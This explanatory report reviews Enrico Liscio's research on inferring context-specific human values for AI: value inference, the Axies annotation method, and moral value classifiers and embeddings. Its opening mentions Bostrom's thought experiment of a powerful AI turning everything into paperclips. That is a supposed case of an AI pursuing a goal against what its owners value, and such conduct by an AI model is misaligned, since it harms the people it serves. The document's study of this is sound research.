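# Enrico Liscio's work on inferring context-specific human values for AI

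## Who is Enrico Liscio, and what does he mean by value inference?

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act in accordance with human values. To do this, a system must first find out which values are relevant to a decision and how the people concerned rank them. A value is an abstract motivation, such as freedom or safety, that drives people's opinions and actions. A person's value preferences are the relative importance they give to different values. Freedom and safety were both relevant to the debate over COVID-19 mask mandates, and people took different sides because they ranked the two differently. Someone who normally puts freedom first might have put safety first during the pandemic.

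Enrico Liscio, an AI researcher in the Netherlands, uses the term "value inference" for finding out what people value. It is the subject of his doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024). The thesis opens with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very powerful AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because nobody told it what else its owners cared about. Getting a system to act on the values it has inferred is a separate task, which Liscio calls operationalization and mostly leaves to others.

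Liscio comes from Forlì, Italy. He took a bachelor's degree in automation engineering at Bologna and a master's in systems and control at TU Delft. Then, according to TU Delft's *Enrico Liscio*, an undated staff page, he spent two and a half years as a deep learning developer and technical lead at Fizyr, working on computer vision for the logistics industry. He began his doctorate in 2020 under Catholijn Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah, who co-authored most of the work, and defended it in April 2024. He stayed in the same Delft group as a postdoc linked to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values in a society run partly by algorithms, and studied how news media frame values such as freedom and security. A paper from January 2026 still lists him at TU Delft. In July 2026, VU Amsterdam's *Veni Research Grant for AI Scientist Enrico Liscio* announced that the Dutch research council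 had funded his next project, on chatbots that learn during a conversation what matters to the user. He plans to test them on voting advice and on lifestyle coaching for people with diabetes.

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year programme that the Dutch education ministry funds through the research council, paid for part of Liscio's doctoral research. Hybrid intelligence means combining people and AI so that each does the part of a task it does better. In *Whose Values Shape AI?*, a Hybrid Society podcast episode with Liscio, Jonker says that writing an email with a chatbot does not yet count. In Jonker's view, the chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, as long as it learns nothing from the exchange and never asks why you want what you asked for.

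### The framework, followed through one town

The framework grew out of a research visit to Barcelona in 2022. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, which appeared in a conference track for "blue sky ideas" and reports no experiment. They illustrate it with Amber, an imaginary citizen whom policy makers consult about COVID-19 rules. The steps are the same for energy policy, on which Liscio and his co-authors have run several experiments, so this report uses energy policy instead and makes Amber a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands. Residents there took part in a consultation on future energy policy in April and May 2020. The municipality wanted their help in shaping the policy and hoped to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met.

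Value inference starts from behavioural data, meaning what people do and the reasons they give for it. The consultation was a participatory value evaluation (PVE), an online survey in which citizens choose among policy options under constraints, for example by dividing a limited number of points, and may explain their choices in a short text. In the papers on PVEs, "motivation" means this text, not the value behind it. Suppose Amber gives most of her points to local power generation. She might want lower bills, cleaner air, or a town that does not rely on imported gas, and her choice alone doesn't show which. If she adds that no foreign government should decide whether her house is warm, her reason becomes much clearer.

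The next step, value identification, produces the list of values relevant to the decision. Psychologists have already proposed some lists. Shalom Schwartz proposed ten general values, meant to hold across cultures and contexts: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranged them in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides, so universalism, or concern for the well-being of others, is opposite achievement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) still uses these ten to sort answers to the World Values Survey. Moral Foundations Theory, from Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, divides moral concerns into five pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Graham and colleagues compare the five to taste receptors,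 which combine to produce the tastes people experience.

Liscio and colleagues think lists like these are too generic for practical use, and they object that experts drew them up without involving the people concerned. In Amber's town, "security" could mean a reliable grid, stable prices or freedom from foreign suppliers, and a council choosing a policy needs to know which. They therefore want context-specific values, such as energy independence, which apply within one context and are defined for it. Liscio and his co-authors built a method called Axies to find these values, in which people name the values and software chooses what they read.

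The third step is estimation, which gives each person a ranking of the values on the list. Researchers traditionally use questionnaires for this, but people answer abstract questions hypothetically, and their answers often don't match what they do. Computer scientists also use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's actions. However, it cannot determine people's preferences and their rationality at the same time. If Amber picks the expensive option, she may care little about cost, or she may have misread the table. This is why researchers are interested in combining choices with motivations. In the thesis, Liscio also adds a step before estimation called value classification, in which a language model detects which of the listed values a text expresses.

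Aggregation then combines the individual rankings into one for the group, and the result depends on which ethical principle someone chooses. A utilitarian consensus lies closest to the majority, while an egalitarian one minimizes the distance to the most dissatisfied person. If nine residents rank energy independence first out of five values and a tenth ranks it last, the utilitarian consensus puts it first and the egalitarian one puts it third. The 2023 paper includes aggregation in value inference, while the thesis covers it in a closing chapter on what comes after inference.

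These steps are repeated as needed. If Amber's estimated ranking looks very different from the town's, an AI agent working on her behalf would look for the reason. The list may lack a value she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from her neighbours at all. Each of these sends the process back to a different step. The agent would ask her about something concrete, such as why she gave no points to a particular option, rather than how much she values security in general. The authors call this self-reflection. They pair it with deliberation, in which Amber discusses the matter with other residents while software moderates, because unmoderated online debate tends to be polarized and to leave people out. The discussion may show that the list needs another value, or that the language model handles the local minority language, Frisian, poorly.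 The authors insist that such corrections should not be fully automatic.

### Why people stay in the process

One reason to involve machines is that there is too much text for people to read carefully. On the podcast, Liscio recalls that about 30,000 people answered a Dutch PVE on relaxing COVID-19 measures, with roughly two written explanations each. A person can read a few hundred of those 60,000 texts, so much of the research is about choosing the right ones.

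Two techniques help with that. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A program can use embeddings to select motivations that lie far apart, so people don't have to read hundreds of similar remarks about reopening restaurants. Active learning means choosing which examples people should look at or label next, so that fewer are needed. In its most common form, a program predicts labels for all the unlabelled texts, gives people the ones with the least certain predictions, learns from their answers and repeats.

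Researchers mostly use the F1 score to measure how well a program labels texts. The score balances missed labels against false ones. It equals 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts correct labels, *FP* false ones and *FN* missed ones. Suppose 90 texts express care and 10 express purity. A program finds 81 of the care texts with 9 false labels, and 2 of the purity texts with 8 false labels. Its F1 is 0.9 for care and 0.2 for purity. Micro F1 pools all the counts and gives 0.83, so a program can score well on it while failing on every rare value. Macro F1 averages the two scores and gives 0.55.

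Liscio and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved in value inference. On the podcast, Liscio argues that AI cannot really understand the trade-offs people make in a new situation, such as the first relaxation of pandemic rules in living memory. Better language models could make that untrue. Liscio and colleagues also argue that value preferences are often implicit, that people can often express them only in concrete situations, and that they change over time. No model, however good, can infer a preference that a person has not yet formed. Their argument from legitimacy would apply even to a system that was always right. They say that people whose values a system infers have to consent to it, need a way to dispute the outcome, and should be able to believe that the procedure is fair.

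Reflecting on one's values with the help of an AI may change the values that the conversation is supposed to reveal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with large language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward a personal focus. If the same happens in a public consultation, an agent that helps residents think about their values would also influence the result.

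In later work, Liscio is more wary of inference. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, criticize approaches that infer values from behavioural traces and treat users as sources of data. They asked 12 people who use language models as research assistants to keep diaries of moments when a model's response did not fit, then ran four workshops on what the participants would like to do about such moments. The participants mostly described unexpected answers and tasks that broke down, and worked back from these to values such as research integrity and sustainability. They rarely described abstract ethical violations. Some saw refusing to use the system as a way of aligning it. With only 12 participants, recruited through academic contacts, the study cannot show what users in general want. But it takes the 2023 feedback loop much further, because users help decide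 what a value means in practice instead of correcting an estimate. The Veni project aims to combine the two ideas, with models that recognize values from conversation while users keep control.

### What the authors leave open

The 2023 paper describes several unsolved problems. People may lie to their agents to get the outcome they want, and an egalitarian consensus is especially vulnerable because a single false report can change it significantly. Nobody has a rule for when an inferred ranking is good enough to base a policy on, a threshold the paper compares to the point in interview research at which further interviews add nothing new. The paper also calls for explanations that people can act on, and for checks that the data do not carry discrimination into the results. In the thesis, Liscio adds that a system would have to notice when a change of situation has changed someone's priorities.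 It would also have to distinguish behaviour that expresses values from behaviour that does not, which people disagree about in cases such as brushing one's teeth.

Liscio also attached ten propositions to the thesis under the heading "opposable and defendable", so they are positions for debate rather than findings. The boldest is that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. Taken literally, this means there is no stored ranking for an AI to discover, although the word "inference" suggests that there is. The proposition explains why he cares so much about context. It also makes the estimates hard to check, because if Amber gives a different ranking a month later, either the first estimate was wrong or she has formed new preferences.

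Other propositions are that decision-support systems require context-specific values, that the way people put values into words depends on context, and that written justifications are necessary for estimating value preferences. The experiments test only whether adding justifications to choices improves the estimate, so they don't show that justifications are necessary. Another proposition is that an AI system's recommendation becomes more persuasive when it is explained in terms of values, which is useful in a health coach but less welcome in a political campaign. Some of the propositions are jokes, including one that large language models can write propositions that are opposable and defendable.

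### What people value and what is right

The project estimates what people value and does not try to establish what is right. In his thesis, Liscio warns against inferring the second from the first. A system that learns from what people say and then makes moral judgments treats the average view as correct. He writes that training on a wide range of opinions helps only partly, because the majority view still emerges as correct. He wants AI systems to take no moral stance and to give people the context they need to judge for themselves.

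That works for a system that informs a council, but it is harder to maintain for an agent that acts on its user's behalf. The obvious objection is that an AI should not adopt whatever its user values, since some people value domination. On the Hybrid Society podcast, Liscio answered that liberal societies allow many rankings of values within limits set by constitutions and legislation, and that he wants the same for artificial agents. He thinks they should start without preloaded values and learn from the people they deal with, but never help anyone to kill or enslave. The host asked whether such limits might amount to censorship, and brought up the Chinese model DeepSeek, which avoids questions critical of China's government. Liscio agreed that this is a danger, and said that setting the limits is a matter for society, not technology.

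This is a reasonable answer for a Dutch municipality, but a much weaker one where the law itself is unjust. The thesis gives the example of authorities in non-liberal countries, who could use value inference to find members of repressed minorities by looking for people whose preferences differ from what the authorities expect. Liscio suggests that regulation could keep each person's ranking on their own agent and release only group results, but a government that wants to find dissidents is unlikely to pass that rule.

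The framework also involves a moral choice about whether the nine residents or the tenth should carry more weight. No amount of data on Súdwest-Fryslân will settle this, because the answer is not a fact about what anyone values. Liscio and his co-authors leave the choice to the decision-maker and offer to show what follows from each option.

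## How does Axies find the values that matter in one context?

Axies (from the Greek word for values) is for drawing up the list of values that people need before they can rank values for Amber's town. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) use privacy to show why the list should fit the context. Privacy is relevant when people share information on social media, but physical health mostly isn't, so the list can leave health out. On social media, it is also more useful to define privacy as control over who collects one's data and passes it on than as being left alone.

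The same value can require opposite actions in different contexts. In *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) imagine a software travel agent whose user wants to travel safely. The agent should suggest a car during a pandemic, to avoid crowds, but public transport at other times, because accidents are less likely.

In a 2022 extension of the Axies study, the team applied the argument to energy policy. A council could ask Amber whether she values preserving the landscape over energy independence, or security over self-direction. The team conjectured that laypeople would find the first question easier to answer, and that policy makers would learn more from the answers. Their experiments don't test this, because no participant had to choose between two values.

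Newer evidence supports part of the argument. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten general values. The participants then ranked the values behind their answers to concrete questions. The questionnaire results and the concrete rankings put pairs of values in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Priorities also reversed between topics. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices.

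A language model translated the participants' concrete values into Schwartz's ten, and its mistakes would pull the score towards 50%. The result is still a good reason to ask people about a specific situation. It is weaker evidence that each situation needs its own list, because a council could instead ask residents to rank Schwartz's ten values for energy policy alone. People also apply some general values in every situation. Arzberger and colleagues ran workshops with researchers who use language models. These researchers named scientific integrity, which is specific to their work, but also sustainability and respect, which they wanted to uphold everywhere.

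### Exploration: reading the opinions that differ most

Axies starts from a collection of opinions about one subject. For its first test, the team used the Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 measures that Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) describe in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*. In spring 2020, participants chose among eight possible relaxations after reading about their likely effects on things such as the healthcare system. One participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." Most readers would see that mental health is the value behind this remark, though it doesn't name one. Axies replaces the abstract question of what a population values with many small questions about which value lies behind a particular opinion.

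A small group of annotators identifies the values. In the exploration phase, each annotator works alone and sees one opinion at a time. They can add a value with a name and some keywords, change an earlier value, or move on to the next opinion. For the value "mental health", the keywords were loneliness, quality of life and stress. When an annotator names a new value, the software suggests five related words.

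The software also decides what each annotator reads next. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns every opinion into an embedding of 768 numbers. Axies gives each value *v* an embedding too, computed from its name *n* and its keywords *k*₁ to *k*ₘ:

*M*(*v*) = *s* / ‖*s*‖, where *s* = *M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)

Here *M* is the embedding of a piece of text. Axies adds the embeddings of the name and the keywords, then divides the sum by its length so that every value's embedding has length 1.

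Axies chooses the next opinion to show an annotator by farthest-first traversal. For each unread opinion, it finds the cosine distance to the nearest item already covered, which can be an opinion that someone in the group has read or a value on the annotator's own list. It then shows the opinion for which this distance is largest. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

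Suppose an annotator has read the nursing-home remark and added "mental health", and three opinions remain. The opinions and distances in this table are invented.

| Unread opinion | Distance to the nursing-home remark | Distance to "mental health" | *d* (the smaller one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents should be able to see their families | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Students are getting depressed in their rooms | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
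| Small restaurants will not survive the summer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Axies shows the restaurant opinion. The opinion about students is farther from the nursing-home remark, but one of the annotator's values already covers the student opinion. If the annotator now adds "economic prosperity", Axies recomputes the distances and moves any other remarks about bankruptcy down the queue.

This is a sensible way to find many different values quickly. But it favours unusual remarks over typical ones by design, so a council cannot tell from the list how many residents hold each value.

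Annotators decide when to stop. They are advised to continue until several new opinions in a row have changed nothing, and a chart of their recent actions helps them see when that happens. They can also ask for opinions close to a particular value to refine it.

### Consolidation: merging the lists

The group then meets to combine its lists. Axies pools the values and shows the two with the most similar embeddings, since those are the most likely to be duplicates. Whoever wrote each value explains it, if necessary by showing the opinions that prompted it. The group can merge the two values, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged, in which case Axies doesn't show that pair again.

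When the list seems finished, the annotators check each entry against Schwartz's account of what makes something a value. They skip his requirement that values transcend contexts, because Axies looks for the values that matter in one context. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, which says what a person who holds that value wants. The goal for economic prosperity was "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

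The software's suggestions were less useful here than intended. Liscio and colleagues report that annotators often looked at a suggested pair and did nothing, and sometimes chose pairs by hand. They suspect that keywords have too much influence on the embeddings. The formula gives each keyword the same weight as the value's name, so the embedding of a value with eight keywords depends mostly on the keywords.

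### What the two groups produced

Four graduate students and two postdocs, all of whom researched values, tried the method. They formed two groups of three, and each group made one list of values for Covid-19 and one for energy. The Covid-19 collection had 59,461 opinions and the energy collection, from the consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, had 3,221. Not all of the annotators were fluent in Dutch, so they read the opinions in machine-translated English.

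Exploration took an average of 69 minutes for Covid-19 and 68 for energy, and consolidation took between 105 and 120 minutes. Each list took about nine person-hours, which a municipality could easily provide. The Covid-19 lists had 11 and 9 values, and the energy lists had 14 and 13.

If the method is reliable, two groups reading about the same subject should produce similar lists. The two energy lists both include community and support, and other entries are close, such as "landscape preservation" and "nature and landscape". But energy independence, sustainability and distrust appear only on the first group's list, while freedom, inevitability and free market economy appear only on the second's.

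Different names can hide similar ideas, so the team also compared how people used the lists. Crowd workers labelled 100 opinions on each subject, with three workers per opinion for each list. An opinion counted as expressing a value if at least two of the three chose it. For a value from each list, with *O*₁ and *O*₂ as the sets of opinions that received them, the team computed the Jaccard similarity:

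*J* = |*O*₁ ∩ *O*₂| / |*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂|

This is the number of opinions with both labels divided by the number with at least one. It revealed some matches between values with different names. The first group's "planning for rainy days" corresponds to the second group's "technical reliability", since both concern being ready for the unexpected. The second group's "fairness" is split between the first group's "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits".

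Liscio and colleagues call the lists consistent because every value overlaps with at least one value on the other list. This standard is easy to meet. If workers gave one value to ten opinions and another to eight, a single shared opinion would be enough, with a similarity of 1/17, or about 0.06. In the 2022 extension, the team acknowledges that they could not test consistency statistically and that the finding needs a better experiment. The lists clearly overlap a lot, but a council that used only one group could miss a value that the other group named.

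### Are the values specific, clear and easy to recognise?

The 2021 study had 60 participants: the six annotators, two people who judged how specific the values were, and 52 crowd workers. The 2022 extension added 20 crowd workers who used Schwartz's list, bringing the total to 80 participants, 72 of them crowd workers. Only the extension provides evidence on whether Axies values are better than general ones.

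Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy making, whom the papers call policy experts, judged the values' specificity. For each value, they rated from 1 to 5 how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about it. In 2021, Covid-19 values scored much higher for Covid-19 policy than for energy policy, and energy values did the reverse. The effect sizes were 0.88 and 0.82 on Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two sets of ratings overlap completely and 1 when every rating in one set is higher than every rating in the other. In 2022, the same students also rated Schwartz's values, and the Axies values for each subject scored significantly higher on that subject than Schwartz's did.

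I expect almost any method that starts from energy opinions would pass this test, because it is obvious which subject a value like "landscape preservation" came from.

The scores also changed between the two years. In 2021, care and representation scored below 3 for the subjects they came from. In 2022, representation again scored below 3 for its subject, as did control, technological innovation and equal opportunities for theirs. Control came from the Covid-19 opinions, yet the judges rated it above 3 for energy and below 3 for Covid-19.

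Crowd workers rated how clear the values were, and 81% of the 47 Axies values scored at least 4 out of 5. Distrust scored lowest. Its defining goal, that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf, is hard to guess from the name. In the 2022 comparison, the Covid-19 values were about as clear as Schwartz's, but the energy values were significantly less clear. The team suggests that specialized values such as energy independence may confuse laypeople, while Schwartz's list has been refined for years. The energy ratings count somewhat against the team's conjecture that laypeople find context-specific values easier to choose between.

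Axies had its best result in the labelling task, where workers found its values in the opinions significantly more often than Schwartz's and agreed significantly more about which opinions contained them. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Average agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, and only two of the ten reached a level usually considered fair. Many Axies values reached that level and a few scored much higher, although agreement was low overall.

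Low agreement is common in this kind of work, even among specialists. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) asked six experts to identify the main Schwartz values in 12 long interviews, and their agreement was 0.389 on a similar scale. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), two people who coded values in survey answers reached 0.49, and they differed mainly because each consistently interpreted certain labels in their own way. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that careless crowd workers are not the only cause of low agreement.

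### What the experiments did not test

Axies is meant to show the benefit of combining people and software, but neither study compared it with a version without the AI components. Perhaps three people who read randomly chosen opinions for 70 minutes would write an equally good list. The team proposes this comparison as future work. The existing experiments support having people derive values from opinions, but provide little evidence about whether farthest-first selection helps.

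The annotators and judges were also all highly educated, aged 20 to 35, and living in the Netherlands. Older residents of a Frisian village might see other values in the same motivations.

Someone has to define the context before Axies can start. The Covid-19 opinions came from residents, so the list of values may not suit healthcare workers, whom the team would treat as a separate context. Whoever chooses the opinions therefore influences the list before annotation begins.

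Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, object that methods like Axies "cannot reason about value preferences". That is true, but Liscio's framework estimates preferences in a separate step, with its own methods. Their proposed alternative would learn how much weight a person gives each value in different contexts, such as a business trip and a holiday. It starts from a fixed set of values, which Axies could supply.

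### Lists that language models propose

In 2021 the team argued that people are necessary because forming an abstraction like a value takes human intelligence. Language models can process all 60,000 opinions, and researchers now use them to propose values as well.

Language models propose too many values. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports 3,307 distinct values expressed by AI in real conversations and 2,483 stated by users. Its taxonomy has five broad domains at the top and context-specific values at lower levels, so readers can choose how much detail to see. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), a language model extracted 3,783 value expressions from explanations of moral judgments. One of them, "emotional well-being of Michael", is context-specific but no use for comparing people. The researchers grouped the expressions by their embeddings and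 asked five human annotators to settle the final list. Four of the five proposed the same list.

Yao and colleagues reverse Axies's division of labour by having software name the values and people choose among them. Seven models, sometimes playing members of 22 cultures, produced 544,447 value expressions. Software grouped these expressions, merged similar groups and split mixed ones, and a language model named the resulting 396 values. For each question, participants saw up to 12 of these values, ranked the relevant ones and could add their own.

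This is much faster, but it gives the models a lot of influence over what people consider. The same study found that models playing members of a culture show less variety than real members and tend to resemble adults under 45 more than older ones. Participants can add a missing value, but someone shown 12 ready-made options may not think of another. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also warns that deriving values from data in this way can reproduce biases in the models' training data. Models can also introduce bias when they apply a list. All four models that Kostina and colleagues tested found security in the interviews far more often than the experts did.

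One compromise is to have people settle the list of values and a model apply it. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University for the Netherlands Red Cross, Brigola (2024) used a hybrid method to identify values in Telegram messages from Ukrainian refugees and displaced people, then used language models to find those values in the messages. The models were significantly more accurate when given a description of each value as well as its name, which is a good reason to have Axies annotators write defining goals at the end, as they do.

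A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a current language model the 3,221 energy opinions, ask for a list of values, and have residents compare it with the two lists that people made. The two human groups disagreed about whether energy independence belonged on the list, so the model could do as well as a third human group without exactly matching either list.

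## Can a text classifier recognise moral values in a new domain, and what does it learn?

Once a council has its list of values, someone has to find them in thousands of motivations. A program can learn to do this from texts that people have labelled, and reusing labels from an earlier debate would save work. But people express the same value differently in each domain (the subject or setting of the texts). Safety is about seat belts in a debate on driving and about face masks in one on the pandemic.

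In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) measured how well a classifier works in a new domain. They used the Moral Foundation Twitter Corpus, a public collection of 35,108 English tweets from seven domains: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, MeToo, Hurricane Sandy, and a set of hate speech and offensive language. Three to eight annotators read each tweet and chose among the ten virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory, or labelled it nonmoral. A label counted if at least half of them chose it. Tweets with no such label also counted as nonmoral, so some "nonmoral" tweets are ones the annotators disagreed about.

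### Training on six debates, testing on a seventh

The team treated each domain in turn as the new one and trained BERT, a small language model from Google, in four ways. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and includes, for comparison, the score of a program that labels every tweet nonmoral.

| Training | New domain, micro | New domain, macro | Old domains, micro | Old domains, macro |
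|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six old domains only | 64.8 | 45.1 | 73.4 | 66.1 |
| New domain only | 73.1 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 30.7 |
| Old domains, then the new one | 74.2 | 54.2 | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.2 |
| None: everything is nonmoral | 46.0 | 5.6 | 45.9 | 5.9 |

Without any labels from the new domain, BERT still does much better than the program that calls everything nonmoral, so some of what it learned carries over. Continuing the training on texts from the new domain, which is called finetuning, raises macro F1 there by 7.5 points compared with training on that domain alone. Micro F1 rises by only about one point, so the gain is mostly on rare values. The Baltimore tweets contain 17 examples of authority, while the other six domains have more than 1,500.

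Finetuning also reduces the amount of labelling needed. A classifier already trained on the other domains did as well with 10% of the new domain's tweets as one trained from scratch on 90% of them. This only works if the domains share a list of values. Axies gives each context its own list, so a council that uses it has no earlier labels to reuse. Context-specific values may tell the council more, but it would have to label more text to train a classifier.

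Finetuning also makes a classifier worse on the domains it was trained on earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. On the six old domains, micro F1 fell from 73.4 to 66.2 and macro F1 from 66.1 to 54.9, mainly because the classifier missed moral content it had previously detected. Even finetuning on 10% of the new tweets lowered micro F1 by 4 points and macro F1 by 7. Forgetting hardly matters to a town that runs one consultation and then discards the classifier. A ministry that wants one classifier for many consultations could train on all the domains together, which scored about as well on old and new domains alike, but it would have to keep all the old texts and retrain for each new consultation.

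The classifier learned almost nothing in one domain, hate speech, which the averages obscure. That set has 4,509 nonmoral tweets and only four that express fairness. The finetuned classifier got a micro F1 of 92.2 there, its highest in any domain, but labelling every tweet nonmoral gives the same score. That baseline has a macro F1 of 8.7, because it scores about 96 on the nonmoral label and zero on the other ten, and the finetuned classifier reached only 9.2. Without this domain, average macro F1 in the new domain is 61.7 with finetuning and 53.0 with training on the new domain alone, so the earlier training still helps.

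Many of the mistakes are ones a person might make. At least one annotator had agreed with the finetuned classifier on 79% of the tweets it mislabelled in the new domain. Liscio and colleagues reasonably call these errors less severe, and suggest training on all the annotators' answers instead of the majority's.

### Which words the classifier relies on

F1 scores show that a classifier does worse in a new domain, but not why. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023), Liscio, Araque and colleagues built Tomea, a method for comparing the words that classifiers rely on in different domains.

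Tomea takes its word scores from SHAP, an existing method for explaining predictions. Suppose a classifier gives a tweet a 0.8 probability of expressing betrayal, but only 0.3 without the word "treason". The word then adds 0.5. Its effect may depend on the rest of the tweet, so SHAP repeats the comparison with different combinations of the other words and averages the results. Tomea adds up each word's scores over all the tweets in a domain and merges different forms of the same word. This produces a lexicon of words and their effects on one moral element (a single virtue or vice) in one domain. Tomea then converts each effect into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the lexicon's average.

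To compare two domains on one moral element, Tomea takes the *n* words that appear in both lexicons. If word *j* scores *a*ⱼ in one domain and *b*ⱼ in the other, the distance for that element is

*m*-distance = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)²) / *n*

The *d*-distance combines the *m*-distances for all ten elements into one number for the pair of domains:

*d*-distance = √(*m*₁² + … + *m*₁₀²)

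All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter are one of the closest pairs of domains, but their lexicons still differ. "Treason" scores 24.6 for betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets and only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter ones. The two domains differ most on subversion. Words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" have a high impact in All Lives Matter, while the high-impact words in Black Lives Matter include "encourage" and "defiance". People posting in the All Lives Matter domain treat subversion as a threat, while those posting in the Black Lives Matter domain often approve of it.

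Tomea's word lists lose information because they keep only each word's total effect, whereas BERT processes the whole tweet. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* that lexicon-based methods often miss moral judgments that depend on context.

To check the *m*-distances, the team showed crowd workers the ten most influential words for one moral element in three domains. The workers rated whether domain A was more like B or C on a six-point scale. The study used 159 workers and collected three answers for each of 1,050 comparisons. The correlation between their answers and Tomea's distances averaged 0.4. It was 0.74 for fairness and 0.63 for betrayal, but only 0.20 for authority and −0.05 for purity.

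By domain, the correlation ranged from 0.31 for the Baltimore protests and Hurricane Sandy to 0.50 for hate speech. The hate-speech result calls for caution because Liscio and colleagues consider that domain's lexicons poor. The annotators saw Tomea's word lists but not the tweets. Their agreement therefore suggests that the distances summarize the lists fairly well, but it can't show that the lists reflect how people talk about morality.

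### Problems with the distances

Dividing the Euclidean distance by *n*, the number of shared words, makes domains with more shared words look closer. If two lexicons differ by exactly 1 on every shared word, the distance is √*n* before the division and 1/√*n* after it. That is 0.1 for 100 shared words and 0.05 for 400, although the classifiers disagree equally about each word. Dividing by √*n* would give 1 in both cases. The team chose *n* to reward domains with more words in common, but the resulting measure mixes the size of the shared vocabulary with differences in moral language.

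The effect could be large. The biggest *d*-distance between any two of the seven domains is only about 1.5 times the smallest, and a pair with a little over twice as many shared words as another pair would look that much closer even if its moral language were no more similar.

Tomea would be very useful if a council could use it to predict whether a classifier will work on a new debate. Liscio and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between the *d*-distance and macro F1 outside a model's own domain, so models did better on domains that were close by Tomea's measure. The relationship did not hold for the hate-speech and Baltimore models, where the correlations were 0.31 and 0.43.

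However, the team trained each of its seven models on the other six domains before finetuning it on its own domain, so the "out-of-domain" tests used domains the model had already trained on. The MeToo model scored 72.3 on the Hurricane Sandy tweets, while the Sandy model scored only 53.9 on held-out Sandy tweets, most likely because the MeToo model had memorised tweets from its training. The −0.79 is therefore better evidence about what models forget than about how they perform in an unfamiliar domain. Training each model on a single domain and comparing the lexicons again would be a much better test.

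### Embeddings that separate moral values

Tomea examines classifiers after training, whereas Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, tried to build moral distinctions into the embeddings. Earlier research found that ordinary sentence embeddings roughly separate things people should do from things they shouldn't. Park and her co-authors asked whether embeddings also separate care from fairness, or loyalty from authority.

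They used contrastive learning, which trains a model to place a text close to a chosen partner and far from other texts. If *h* is the text's embedding and *h*⁺ its partner's, the model tries to minimize

*ℓ* = −log [exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*h*, *h*ⱼ⁺)/*τ*)]

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the partners of all the texts in the current batch, and *τ* sets how strongly differences in similarity count. For example, with *τ* = 1 and a batch of two texts, if a text has a similarity of 0.9 to its own partner and 0.1 to the other text's partner, the loss is 0.37. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.17.

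What the model learns depends on how each tweet's partner is chosen. The supervised version pairs a tweet about harm and betrayal with another tweet that has the same two labels. It also moves the tweet away from a counterexample, which expresses either the opposite virtues, care and loyalty, or values from other foundations, such as cheating and purity. The self-supervised version uses no human labels. It pairs each tweet with a second encoding of the same tweet, made with random parts of the network switched off.

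Only the supervised version produced clear groups, and even those overlapped a lot. To test the embeddings, the team sorted the words of an independent moral dictionary into ten clusters and measured the share of words that belonged to the most common moral element in their cluster. The share was 71% with supervised training, 56% with the original embeddings, and 45% with self-supervised training, so training on the tweets without labels made the embeddings worse. The supervised clusters also reflected peculiarities of the corpus. Care and purity ended up fairly close together, probably because many tweets about Hurricane Sandy mentioned God.

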